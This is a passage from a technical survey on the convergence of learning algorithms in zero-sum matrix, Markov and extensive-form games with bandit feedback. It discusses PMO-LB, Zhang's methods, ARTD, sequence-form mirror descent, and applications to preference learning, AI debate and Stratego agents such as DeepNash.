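| Uncoupled Regularized EXP3 with doubling | Root-mean-square | Yes | Shared random number, two copies | $d/\varepsilon^4$ |
| A2L | High probability | Yes | Averaging, long phases | $d/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Log-barrier | High probability | Yes | None | $d^8/\varepsilon^4$ |

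## Faster convergence when the trainer records both players' actions

A developer who runs both sides of self-play can log every action. The $t^{-1/4}$ limit on the current policy assumes that nobody sees the maximizing player's actions, so it need not apply in this case.

In the games behind that limit, the minimizing player can hardly tell the sign of $\varepsilon$ from its losses when its opponent is near equilibrium. But it can if it sorts those losses by the column its opponent played. With $\varepsilon=\pm0.01$, playing the first row against the first column loses with probability 0.657 in one game and 0.677 in the other. Against the second column, the difference is the same size in the opposite direction. Ignoring constants, 40,000 plays of the row are enough to tell the games apart, however close the opponent is to equilibrium.

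Fiegel and colleagues (2025) point out that if the players use each action in a non-negligible share of rounds, they can estimate every entry of the matrix to within order $t^{-1/2}$. Playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix then gives a gap of the same order. That condition fails as play approaches an equilibrium that leaves some actions unused.

Players often see each other's actions outside self-play too, as when companies see their competitors' prices. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, call this feedback "informed" and the usual kind "uninformed". Players who use informed feedback are not uncoupled in the sense used so far, but they may still not need to coordinate. In Hait and colleagues' algorithm, each player computes its own policy from the shared record, without messages or shared random numbers.

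### Why the players can't just drop bad actions

The simplest way to keep data coming in is to explore at random. Suppose each player follows the equilibrium of the matrix estimated so far, but picks a uniformly random action a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. Exploration adds order $\alpha$ to the gap. If neither player's estimated policy uses its action in some pair, that pair comes up only when both players explore at once and happen to pick it, which is a fraction $(\alpha/d)^2$ of rounds. After $t$ rounds, the error in that entry is about $d/(\alpha\sqrt t)$. Balancing the two terms gives

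$$\alpha=\sqrt d\;t^{-1/4}.$$

With 10 actions and a million rounds, both terms are 0.1. Hait and colleagues prove a high-probability bound of this order, so naive exploration has the same exponent as the best method for players who don't see each other's actions.

Two earlier algorithms, published in 2020 by Bai and Jin and by Xie and colleagues, do use observed actions efficiently. Their mean gap over all rounds falls like $t^{-1/2}$, but the current policy may not converge.

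With only one player, the learner can drop each action once the data show that it is clearly worse than another, and play the remaining ones about equally often. The learner always has enough data on the actions it keeps, because playing an action reveals how good that action is.

In a game, playing a pair of actions doesn't reveal how exploitable that pair is. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with a game which, rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, has the matrix

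$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]1&\tfrac12&\tfrac12-\theta\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12+\theta&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\theta$ is a small positive number that the players don't know. Consider the pair (3,3), the third row and third column. The minimizing player could save $\theta$ by switching to row 2, and the maximizing player could gain $\theta$ by switching to column 2, so the gap is $2\theta$. Playing (3,3) only ever produces losses that average $\tfrac12$. To learn $\theta$, the players have to sample (2,3) or (3,2), and each of those pairs has a gap of $\tfrac12+\theta$.

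Players who eliminate clearly bad pairs would soon drop both of them, while their estimate of $\theta$ was still rough, and could then never find out how exploitable (3,3) is. Players who keep the bad pairs to learn every pair's gap accurately would have to spend a constant fraction of all rounds on very bad play, because estimating $\theta$ to within $t^{-1/2}$ takes on the order of $t$ samples. Saha and Krishnamurthy used the same matrix in 2022 to show that an algorithm with accurate estimates of every pair's gap cannot have regret of order $\sqrt t$.

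The solution is to stop trying to measure every pair of actions. The pair (1,1) is an exact equilibrium of this game, and players who settle on it never need to know $\theta$.

### Solving an estimated game with a log-barrier

The algorithm of Hait and colleagues, PMO-LB, works in epochs of doubling length. Epoch $s$ lasts $2^{s-1}$ rounds. At its start, each player estimates every entry of the matrix by averaging the losses observed for that pair of actions in the previous epoch. Both players then compute the equilibrium of

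$$\hat L_s(\mu,\nu)-\tau_s\sum_a\log\mu(a)+\tau_s\sum_b\log\nu(b)$$

and play it unchanged until the epoch ends. Here $\hat L_s$ is the expected loss under the estimated matrix, and $\tau_s$ is of order $d\,2^{-s/2}$, up to logarithms. The number of policies grows only like $\log t$. In a million rounds, the players use 20.

The log-barrier is the same regularizer as in the method of Fiegel and colleagues (2026), but here the players solve a whole game with it instead of taking small steps, and they use plain averages instead of importance-weighted estimates. As before, an action becomes rare only if it looks clearly bad. At the regularized equilibrium, the slope of a player's objective is the same for each of its actions, which gives

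$$\hat L_s(\mu_s,b)-\hat L_s(\mu_s,\nu_s)=d\tau_s-\frac{\tau_s}{\nu_s(b)}$$

for every action $b$ of the maximizing player. The left side is how much that player would gain, in the estimated game, by switching to $b$. With $d=10$ and $\tau_s=0.001$, an action with probability 0.01 must look 0.09 worse than the current policy, and an action with probability 0.001 must look 0.99 worse.

This margin protects against estimation errors. The players have fewer samples of a rare action, so the error in its estimated payoff grows like $1/\sqrt{\nu_s(b)}$. But the margin grows like $1/\nu_s(b)$. If an action becomes 100 times rarer, the error grows tenfold and the margin a hundredfold. Writing $k$ for the size of the error when the probability is 1, the most that the player can really gain from $b$, beyond the $d\tau_s$ already in the formula, is

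$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{\nu_s(b)}}-\frac{\tau_s}{\nu_s(b)}\le\frac{k^2}{4\tau_s}.$$

After $t$ rounds, $k$ is of order $d^{3/2}t^{-1/2}$ and $\tau_s$ of order $d\,t^{-1/2}$, so both contributions to the gap are of order $d^2t^{-1/2}$. The same argument applies to the minimizing player.

One step is missing. The data come from the previous epoch's policies, so an action that was rare then and common now would have a larger error than this calculation allows. Most of the work in the proof goes into ruling this out. Hait and colleagues show that no action's probability rises by more than a factor of $16d$ from one epoch to the next. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap at every round $t$ is then at most of order

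$$d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(d\log t/\delta)}{t}}.$$

They suspected that the factor $d^2$ was larger than necessary.

### A test on security games

Hait and colleagues tested PMO-LB on two games from a generator that Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) describe in *GUARD*. The generator builds games from open data because random matrices can be misleading test cases. Both games place one mobile defender and four or five stationary attackers on a seven-by-seven grid. The games' loss matrices are 61 by 21 and 39 by 35. Each algorithm played 10 million rounds, and the results are averages over 10 runs.

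PMO-LB consistently had a smaller gap than any of the five baselines: the 2023 entropy method with capped estimates, A2L, the explore-or-exploit method, the log-barrier method for unobserved actions, and naive exploration. From round 10,000 on, the measured exponents of most of the algorithms agreed with the theory.

Only naive exploration and PMO-LB used the opponent's actions, so any advantage PMO-LB had over the other four algorithms could come from better information rather than a better algorithm. The test was also narrow, using only two games from one generator. Still, PMO-LB did much better than its proven bound, which for games of this size is far above 1 after 10 million rounds and so guarantees nothing.

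### Averaging again, with the opponent's action known

In September 2026, Zhang reduced the factor $d^2$ to $\sqrt d$ with a method closer to A2L. As in A2L, the policies in play are averages of auxiliary policies that the players never use directly. Call the auxiliary policies $u_t$ and $v_t$. To update $u_t$, the minimizing player needs its actions' losses against $v_t$, but its opponent is playing the average $\nu_t$. A2L recovers these losses by subtraction, at the cost of very long phases. A player who sees $b_t$ can instead reweight each observation:

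$$\hat g_t(a)=\frac{\ell_t}{\mu_t(a)}\cdot\frac{v_t(b_t)}{\nu_t(b_t)}\ \text{ if } a=a_t,\qquad \hat g_t(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The first factor is the usual importance weight. The second corrects for the opponent having drawn its action from $\nu_t$ instead of $v_t$, and the estimate's mean is exactly $L(a,v_t)$. If $v_t$ plays some action half the time and $\nu_t$ plays it a fifth of the time, the second factor gives each observation of that action a weight of 2.5. The algorithm also adds a small term to the denominator, as EXP3-IX does. Each player has to know its opponent's policies to compute these ratios. It can work them out from the shared record, so it in effect runs both sides of the algorithm.

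The estimate becomes very noisy when an auxiliary policy favours an action that the policy in play rarely uses. Zhang limits the damage in two ways. First, the auxiliary policies enter the average with a weight that shrinks when the ratios are large:

$$w_t=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{d}{\sum_a u_t(a)/\mu_t(a)+\sum_b v_t(b)/\nu_t(b)}\Big\}.$$

When the auxiliary and played policies agree, every ratio is 1 and the weight is $\tfrac12$. Second, the update is multiplicative weights with an extra factor:

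$$u_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ u_t(a)\,e^{-\eta w_t\hat g_t(a)}\,\frac{\mu_t(a)}{\mu_{t+1}(a)}.$$

If $u_t$ plays an action more often than $\mu_t$ does, averaging raises the action's probability in $\mu_{t+1}$, so the extra factor is below 1 and limits how strongly the auxiliary policy favors that action. In the regret bound, this correction produces a negative term that grows with the distance between the auxiliary and played policies. The variance of the estimates grows with the same distance, but the weights $w_t$ keep the variance small enough for the negative term to cancel it.

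The algorithm also runs in phases. Each phase starts from the pair of policies that the last one produced, and ends when the total averaging weight is four times its initial value. The starting pair keeps a share of the average throughout, so there is no burst of bad play after a restart. If the gap is at most $e$ at the start of a phase, it stays below $1.25e$ during the phase and is below $e/2$ at the end. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap at every round is at most

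$$C\sqrt{\frac dt}\,\Big[\log\frac{dt}{\delta}\Big]^{3/2}$$

for some constant $C$. Each round takes on the order of $d$ operations and the same amount of memory, since the players never store the $d^2$ entries of the matrix.

No algorithm can have a better worst-case rate, except by logarithmic factors. If all the columns of the loss matrix are identical, the opponent's action has no effect, and the minimizing player faces an ordinary bandit problem with $d$ actions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed in 2004 that finding an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ observations. Seeing the opponent's action doesn't help in this case, so no algorithm can guarantee that the gap falls faster than order $\sqrt{d/t}$ in every game.

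The result is only weeks old, and the paper includes no experiments. Zhang reports using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to help with calculations in the proofs and to check them.

### Rounds needed, with and without constants

The table compares high-probability guarantees that hold at every round, for a target gap $\varepsilon$. It ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Players see both actions | Rounds for gap $\varepsilon$ | With $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
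|---|---|---|---|
| Log-barrier (Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) | No | $d^8/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{16}$ |
| A2L | No | $d/\varepsilon^5$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Naive exploration | Yes | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{10}$ |
| PMO-LB (Hait and colleagues) | Yes | $d^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| Adaptive averaging (Zhang) | Yes | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^5$ |

At a thousand rounds a second, $10^5$ rounds take less than two minutes.

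The constants matter a great deal here. With 10 actions per player and $\delta=0.01$, the constants in the proof for PMO-LB give a bound of 0.01 only after about $3.5\times10^{13}$ rounds. Zhang's explicit parameters imply somewhere between $3\times10^{11}$ and $6\times10^{13}$ rounds, depending on the run. Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, which doesn't use the opponent's actions, needs about $1.4\times10^{13}$ for its weaker root-mean-square guarantee. So at this size and accuracy, the proven bounds don't show that recording both actions saves any time. It must eventually do so as the target gap shrinks, because halving the gap takes 4 times as many rounds with observed actions and 16 times as many without.

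### Preference learning and debate

Preference learning, in which a language model learns from judgments about which of two responses is better, fits this feedback model well. One can treat it as a zero-sum game in which each player submits a response and tries to have it preferred. The trainer chooses both responses, so it always knows both actions. Bandit researchers call this the dueling bandit problem. Earlier work on it bounded regret, while Hait and colleagues' theorem gives a last-iterate guarantee.

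But seeing both responses is of little use if the informative ones never come up. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study a standard method that compares responses drawn from its own current policy. A penalty of strength $\tau$ keeps that policy close to a reference model. They construct a game in which the gap stays above a constant, with probability at least $1-\delta$, until the number of samples exceeds

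$$\tfrac{\delta}{4}\,e^{1/(4\tau)}.$$

With $\tau=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 900 million samples. A response can badly exploit the policy even though neither the policy nor the reference model is likely to produce it, so the comparison that would reveal the weakness never happens. Nan and colleagues remove the exponential dependence by training a second policy to find opponents against which the comparisons are poorly learned. Their proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the equilibrium. When they used a practical version to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it improved on the baselines they tested.

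Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, avoid the penalty. They prove that if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, the current policy under optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly after an initial phase, at a rate that depends on the game. This is a strong assumption when the responses are texts, since most possible texts are gibberish.

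A debate trainer also has both debaters' texts and the judge's score. This removes one reason to expect slow convergence, but only if each debater's updates also use the other's text.

The number of actions is a much bigger obstacle. If a critique is 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible critiques. The $\sqrt{d/t}$ bound is meaningless at that size, and the matching lower bound means no algorithm can do better while treating every text as an unrelated action. PMO-LB would also need to see the same pair of texts many times to estimate one matrix entry, but in practice almost no pair would repeat. A neural debater has to generalize from one argument to similar ones, which none of these theorems cover.

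The theorems would apply if the developer reduced the game to a short list of strategies. For example, if each role had 10 saved checkpoints and each action were a choice of checkpoint, the matrix would have only 100 entries. The players could then quickly learn a near-equilibrium mixture of checkpoints. But a small gap in that game would only mean that neither player could gain much by switching to any checkpoint on the list, and a new argument could still beat all of them.

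## Games with several moves

The theorems so far treat everything a player does in a game as one action. In a longer debate, a debater makes an argument, reads the reply and then chooses again. Markov games and extensive-form games model these separate choices.

A Markov game moves between a finite number of states. Both players see the current state $s$, choose actions $a$ and $b$ at the same time, and produce a loss with mean $L_s(a,b)$. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on $s$, $a$ and $b$. Play goes on indefinitely and can return to earlier states. A loss $k$ rounds ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as a loss now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

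An extensive-form game is a tree. Play starts at the root, follows one branch at each move and stops at a leaf. Players may not know where in the tree they are, as in poker, where they can't see each other's cards. Positions that a player cannot tell apart form a single decision point.

A multi-turn debate resembles an extensive-form game, because every argument lengthens the transcript, so no position can come up twice. The game is simple because both debaters can read the whole transcript. Information is hidden only in special cases, such as when each debater must commit to an answer before seeing the other's. One can also describe a debate as a Markov game with one state per transcript, but the theory of Markov games relies on repeated visits to every state.

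### Local games that keep changing

A policy in a Markov game has a distribution over actions for each state. Let $V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the expected discounted loss from state $s$ onward. The exploitability gap is now the largest gap from any starting state:

$$\mathrm{EG}(\mu,\nu)=\max_s\Big[\max_{\nu'}V^{\mu,\nu'}(s)-\min_{\mu'}V^{\mu',\nu}(s)\Big].$$

Suppose the players have an estimate $w(s)$ of each state's equilibrium value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it lies between 0 and 1. The choice at state $s$ is then a matrix game with entries

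$$Q^w_s(a,b)=(1-\gamma)L_s(a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,w(s'),$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. With correct values, the players could solve each of these local games separately. But they have to learn the values during play, and a new estimate for one state changes the local games of the states that lead to it.

For example, suppose a state has no immediate losses. If both players choose their first action, the game moves to state X. If both choose their second, it moves to Y, and otherwise it moves to Z. With estimated values $w(X)=w(Y)=0.5$ and $w(Z)=0$, both players' local equilibrium policies use each action half the time. If the estimate for X drops to 0.25, the equilibrium probability of the first action rises to two thirds, so the players' target changes even though neither has visited the state in the meantime.

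*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning*, the 2023 paper by Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng, limits this movement by assuming that the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most a fixed number of rounds, $M$, whichever stationary policies (policies that don't change over time) the two players use. The values then have little time to change between two visits to the same state.

At each state, the players run the entropy method with capped estimates, using the observed loss plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. On the $n$th visit, they also move the state's value estimate a fraction $n^{-9/(9+v)}$ of the way toward that sum. With high probability, the gap of the current policies at every round is of order

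$$t^{-1/(9+v)}$$

for any fixed $v>0$. The small number $v$ makes the value steps slightly larger than $1/n$. With steps of exactly $1/n$, an initial error in the values would shrink only like $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$, which is $n^{-0.1}$ for $\gamma=0.9$.

Choosing a very small $v$ greatly increases another factor in the bound, $M^{2+1/v}$. At $v=1$, the rate is $t^{-1/10}$ and the factor is $M^3$. At $v=0.1$, the rate improves slightly, to $t^{-1/9.1}$, but the factor becomes $M^{12}$. For $M=100$, the factor grows from $10^6$ to $10^{24}$.

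### Path convergence

Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng also study Markov games without the travel-time assumption. There they prove a weaker property, path convergence, which means that the following average approaches zero:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{\nu}Q^\star_{s_t}(\mu_t,\nu)-\min_{\mu}Q^\star_{s_t}(\mu,\nu_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state in round $t$, and $Q^\star$ is the local game with the true equilibrium values, without the rescaling by $1-\gamma$. Each term measures what the players could gain by deviating in the current round if both played an equilibrium from the next round on.

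The average is at most a constant times $T^{-1/10}$. The proof shows that the bracket exceeds a threshold $u$ in at most a constant times $u^{-9}$ rounds, so the average is at most of order $u+u^{-9}/T$. Choosing $u=T^{-1/10}$ balances the two terms. The constant includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-16}$, which is $10^{16}$ for $\gamma=0.9$.

Path convergence implies that the players use near-equilibrium policies at the states they visit, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It guarantees little about states they rarely visit. If both debaters abandon an argument early in training, they may never learn to answer it, and an opponent who makes that argument after training could win. The average can still approach zero because it is calculated as if the reply to that argument were perfect.

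### Separating value estimation from policy learning

Zhang published the method for observed actions in September 2026 and improved the rate for Markov games to $t^{-1/4}$ the following month. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* keeps the travel-time assumption but does not require the players to know $M$.

The 2023 method uses one value estimate per state for two conflicting purposes: averaging noisy samples, which works best with large steps, and defining the local games, which should change slowly. Zhang's algorithm, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), uses a fast average $z(s)$ for the first purpose and a slow estimate $w(s)$ for the second. Temporal difference (TD) learning is the standard technique for learning a state's value from the observed loss and the estimated value of the next state.

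ARTD divides play into "covers", each of which ends once the game has visited every state at least once. During a cover, $w$ and the regularization strength $\tau$ stay fixed. In each round, the players do the following:

1. They compute the target $Y_t=(1-\gamma)\ell_t+\gamma w(s_{t+1})$, whose mean is the entry of the local game for the actions they chose.
2. Each player takes a log-barrier mirror descent step at the current state, using a rescaled version of $Y_t-w(s_t)$ as its loss. (The maximizing player reverses the sign.) A small minimum probability keeps every action in use.
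3. They move $z(s_t)$ a small fraction of the way toward $Y_t$.

At the end of the cover, they update every state's value:

$$w(s)\leftarrow w(s)+\beta\,\mathrm{clip}\big(z(s)-w(s),-\tau,\tau\big).$$

Clipping replaces any difference above $\tau$ with $\tau$ and any difference below $-\tau$ with $-\tau$. A value can therefore move by at most $\beta\tau$, however wrong it is, which gives the policies time to adapt to the new local games. Both players see the states and can work out $\ell_t$ from their own payoffs, so they compute the same $z$, $w$ and $\tau$ without communicating.

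The players then lower $\tau$, at a speed that depends on the remaining value error. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $z(s)$ and $w(s)$ over all states, before the value update. With $d$ actions per player, the update is

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2\big(\frac1{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{2d}\big)}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\max\{\tau,\Delta\}}\right).$$

If $\Delta$ is ten times $\tau$, then $\tau$ falls at a tenth of its normal speed.

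This matters because accurate play in the local games is not enough if the values behind those games are wrong. Zhang bounds the full gap by

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\text{largest local gap}+\text{largest value error}\Big),$$

where the value error at a state is the difference between $w(s)$ and the equilibrium value of its local game. Once $z$ is accurate, a badly wrong value moves by $\beta\tau$ toward its target in each cover, while changes in other values move the target by at most $\gamma\beta\tau$. The error therefore shrinks by at least $(1-\gamma)\beta\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ too quickly would make the value steps too small to keep up.

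The value step size $\beta$ is proportional to $\tau^4$ when $\tau$ is small. Each cover then reduces $\tau$ by a fraction of order $\tau^4$, so reaching a given $\tau$ takes on the order of $\tau^{-4}$ covers. A cover lasts about $M$ rounds, ignoring logarithms, and the gap is proportional to $\tau$. This gives the final bound, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\frac{2d\,(M+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,(t+1)^{1/4}}.$$

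The bound holds with high probability for all rounds and starting states at once. The number of states affects it only through $M$ and logarithms. With two actions per player, $M=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the gap can be as large as 10. If the unstated constant were 1, the bound would fall to 1 after about 2.8 trillion rounds.

Two earlier methods, by Wei and colleagues in 2021 and Chen and colleagues in 2024, achieve a rate of $t^{-1/8}$ for the final policy when their settings are tuned to a known number of rounds. ARTD also learns a best response to any opponent whose policy settles down, even if that opponent uses a different algorithm. The proof is only days old, and Zhang again used GPT-6 Astra to help with and check the calculations.

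### Why the travel-time assumption fails for debate

A single debate never returns to an earlier position, so it cannot satisfy the assumption. Playing debates one after another brings the players back to the empty transcript, but not necessarily to every other position. The assumption covers every pair of stationary policies, including pairs that never use a particular opening argument and so never reach a transcript that begins with that argument.

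ARTD's minimum probability keeps every argument possible, but that minimum shrinks with $\tau$. Suppose a position comes after five arguments, each used with probability 0.01. The debaters reach it about once in 10 billion debates, and the cover cannot end until they do. Covers could therefore keep getting longer as training continues, and the $t^{-1/4}$ rate would no longer follow.

A trainer could fix this in a small debate by starting from random transcripts. A debate with six alternating turns and ten possible arguments at each turn has 111,111 positions where a debater must move. If every debate starts at one of these positions, chosen uniformly at random, the expected time to reach any given position is at most about 123,000 rounds, whatever policies the debaters use. The fourth root of that number is only about 19, so the effect on the bound is modest. But the trainer needs a list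 of all the positions, which is impossible to make when the arguments are free text.

### The sequence form

Extensive-form theory does not require repeated visits within a game. Its difficulty is that the expected loss is not linear in the action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late decision is a product of earlier probabilities. The sequence form makes the loss linear again by storing those products. For each decision point $s$ and action $a$, it records

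$$x(s,a)=\prod_h\mu(a_h\mid s_h),$$

where the product runs over the player's own moves on the way to $s$, plus the action $a$ itself. With perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each decision point. (The same products give the correct weights for averaging policies in games with several moves.)

Suppose a player continues with probability 0.4 and then plays Left with probability 0.25. The sequence form contains 0.4 for continuing, 0.1 for Left and 0.3 for Right. The last two numbers must add up to the first. If $y$ is the maximizing player's sequence form, the expected loss is

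$$\sum_{i,j}x_i\,G_{ij}\,y_j,$$

where $G$ combines the losses with the probabilities of chance events. This has the same form as the expected loss in a matrix game, with different constraints on $x$ and $y$. It is also compact. In the six-turn debate, the first debater has 10,101 decision points and therefore $10^{10{,}101}$ complete plans, but its sequence form has only 101,010 entries.

Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, used this form to extend optimistic mirror descent to game trees under payoff-vector feedback. Their most practical versions use a dilated regularizer,

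$$\psi(x)=\sum_s\alpha_s\,x(p_s)\,\psi_0\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

A dilated regularizer applies an ordinary regularizer $\psi_0$, such as negative entropy, at each decision point $s$. It weights the term at $s$ by a constant $\alpha_s$ times $x(p_s)$, the entry of the player's strategy $x$ for their previous move on the way to $s$ (or 1 if there is none). The mirror descent step then splits into a small update for each decision point, and the player computes these updates from the end of the tree backward.

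With entropy, the current policies converge linearly if the game has only one equilibrium. The theorem requires a learning rate of at most $1/(8N)$, where $N$ is the total number of sequence-form entries. For the six-turn debate, this limit is about $10^{-7}$. In Leduc poker, Lee and colleagues used a much larger rate because the permitted one took too long to show improvement. Even with the larger rate, the averaged policies of CFR+, a leading poker solver, did better. In the smaller Kuhn poker and a pursuit game, the current policies of the optimistic methods did much better than CFR+.

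They also prove that the current policy of plain CFR can diverge in rock-paper-scissors. CFR runs a separate learner at each decision point. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* that each learner faces a changing environment, because its losses depend on decisions that other learners control, much as the local games shift in Markov games. They prove that with regularization added to CFR, the best policy so far comes within order $T^{-1/4}$ of equilibrium.

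Liu and colleagues use regularization to remove the assumption of a single equilibrium for optimistic mirror descent with a dilated regularizer. With $\tau$ fixed, the policies converge linearly to the regularized equilibrium. They also make a stronger claim, a rate of about $1/t$ at every round as $\tau$ shrinks, but Cai, Luo and colleagues found a gap in its proof.

### The log-barrier method on a game tree

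With bandit feedback, a player sees losses only at the decision points it visits. Fiegel and colleagues (2026) extend their log-barrier method to this case by replacing action probabilities with sequence-form entries. The importance-weighted estimate, for example, divides the loss at each visited pair $(s,a)$ by $x(s,a)$. The regularizer is

$$\Psi(x)=-\sum_{s,a}\log x(s,a).$$

Fiegel and colleagues call this a dilation, although the formula simply applies the log-barrier to every entry of the sequence form.

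As in a matrix game, the log-barrier keeps the noise bounded, here at order $H$ for a game with $H$ moves. The rest of the matrix-game proof carries over, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap after every game $t$ is at most

$$2K\tau\log\Big(\frac{t+T_0}{\delta}\Big)(t+T_0)^{-1/4}.$$

Here $K$ is the total number of decision-point and action pairs across both players, $\tau$ is the constant in the regularization schedule, and $T_0$ is the offset from the matrix-game version.

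Matrix games are a special case of extensive-form games, so under the assumptions of the lower bound by Fiegel and colleagues (2025), no method can improve the exponent for every extensive-form game. That limit need not apply to a debate with a visible transcript, where each debater sees the other's moves. The $t^{-1/4}$ result of Maiti and colleagues also covers sequence forms, because these are convex sets with a bilinear loss, but it requires exact expected payoffs.

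Each update takes at least on the order of $K$ operations because it changes the whole tree. In the six-turn debate, the debaters have to update more than a million numbers after making six moves. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether a player could update only the part of the tree it has just visited.

### What the bound implies for a six-turn debate

With ten possible arguments at each turn, the number of pairs is

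$$K=10+10^2+10^3+10^4+10^5+10^6=1{,}111{,}110.$$

If we set every factor except $2K$ and $t^{-1/4}$ to one, the bound falls below 0.1 only after $(20K)^4$, or about $2\times10^{29}$, games. At a thousand games a second, that would take about $8\times10^{18}$ years. Even these figures are too low, because the proof requires a large $\tau$.

When the loss is the probability of losing the debate, the gap is at most 1. The simplified bound stays above 1 until about $2\times10^{25}$ games, so it gives no information about the gap before then. The bound has to hold for every game with this many pairs, so the debaters may not need that many games.

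Some of the dependence on $K$ comes from the algorithm itself. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each of the first debater's opening arguments appears in the regularizer 10,101 times, once for itself and once for each later pair that depends on it. If nine of the ten openings are clearly bad, the regularizer keeps them in use and adds roughly $91{,}000\,\tau_t$ to the gap of the regularized equilibrium once $\tau_t$ is small. With $\tau_t=t^{-1/4}$, that contribution stays above 0.1 for about $7\times10^{23}$ games. The method would therefore probably be very slow on this tree even with a tighter proof.

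A much simpler procedure can solve the same debate. The trainer has the judge score each of the million complete transcripts about 3,800 times. With 99% probability, all the estimated win probabilities are then within 0.05 of their true values, by Hoeffding's inequality. The trainer works backward from the last turn, choosing the best argument at each position. The resulting policies have a gap of at most 0.1 after about 4 billion games, or 44 days at a thousand games a second. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, a million games are enough to find an exact equilibrium. With this procedure, learning is not uncoupled and the debaters don't play well during training, but neither matters if the trainer controls both debaters and deploys only the final policy.

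## Training neural policies and testing how exploitable the last one is

Stratego has about $10^{535}$ possible positions and free-text debate has too many transcripts to list, so a program that plays either has to store its policy in a neural network. The network computes action probabilities for any position from one set of weights, so training on one position also changes the policy at others. The convergence proofs described so far don't allow for this. Developers have kept the update rules from the theory, dropped many of its assumptions, and then tried to measure how exploitable the resulting policy is.

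### How DeepNash learned Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand, but usually learn a piece's type only when it fights. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash with the moving-reference scheme described earlier, in which each stage ends by making the current policies the new references. The regularization enters through the reward. In a matrix game, the minimizing player's loss $\ell$ becomes

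$$\ell+\tau\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\tau\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}.$$

On average, the added terms equal the Kullback–Leibler penalties of the regularized game.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the scheme with matching pennies, the two-action game used throughout the earlier sections. Both reference policies start by playing the first action 99.9% of the time. The regularization strength is $\tau=0.1$, with losses between 0 and 1. They give the policies after the first stage, and solving the same equations again gives the next two.

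| Stage | $\mu$, first action | $\nu$, first action | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

In Stratego, every step became an approximation.

| Step | In the theory | In DeepNash |
|---|---|---|
| Regularize | Exact expected payoffs, separate probabilities at each decision point | Sampled games, one network for all positions |
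| Converge | Train until the policies reach the regularized equilibrium | Train for a fixed number of steps |
| Reset | Use that equilibrium as the reference | Use a moving average of the network's weights, and phase it in gradually |
| Deploy | Play the converged policy | Remove rare moves and add hand-written rules |

The reference changed every 10,000 learning steps for the first 100 stages and less often after that. Training took about 7.2 million steps with 768 games each, or roughly 5.5 billion games.

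The changes at deployment address a problem that the regularization helps cause. The network gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. A Stratego game can last 1,000 moves per player, and a player with a 0.1% chance of a losing blunder on each move has a 63% chance of making at least one in that time. Perolat and colleagues point out that an opponent could exploit this by making harmless moves until the blunder comes. They therefore removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the other probabilities, both late in training and during play. This has its own risk, because a policy that is too predictable is also exploitable.

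In Stratego, DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. It also won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games site, which put it third in the rankings. Perolat and colleagues call its policy an approximate equilibrium, but they didn't measure its exploitability because they considered computing a best response in Stratego intractable.

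DeepNash shows how little self-play can reveal about a policy's weaknesses. After seeing it make mistakes against humans, its developers added two hand-written rules. One used the network's own value estimates to veto obvious errors, and the other helped DeepNash keep track of what earlier moves had revealed. Neither rule significantly improved DeepNash's win rate against a copy without it, because the copy had not learned to exploit the mistakes that the rule prevented.

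In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos, DeepNash's best-known successor, for a few thousand dollars. They started with strong regularization and large policy updates and reduced both together. The theory also suggests reducing them together, since without a forecast the learning rate $\eta$ has to stay small relative to $\tau$ to prevent circling. At each move, Ataraxos also runs a search and updates its policy once more, so opponents face a slightly different policy from the one training produced.

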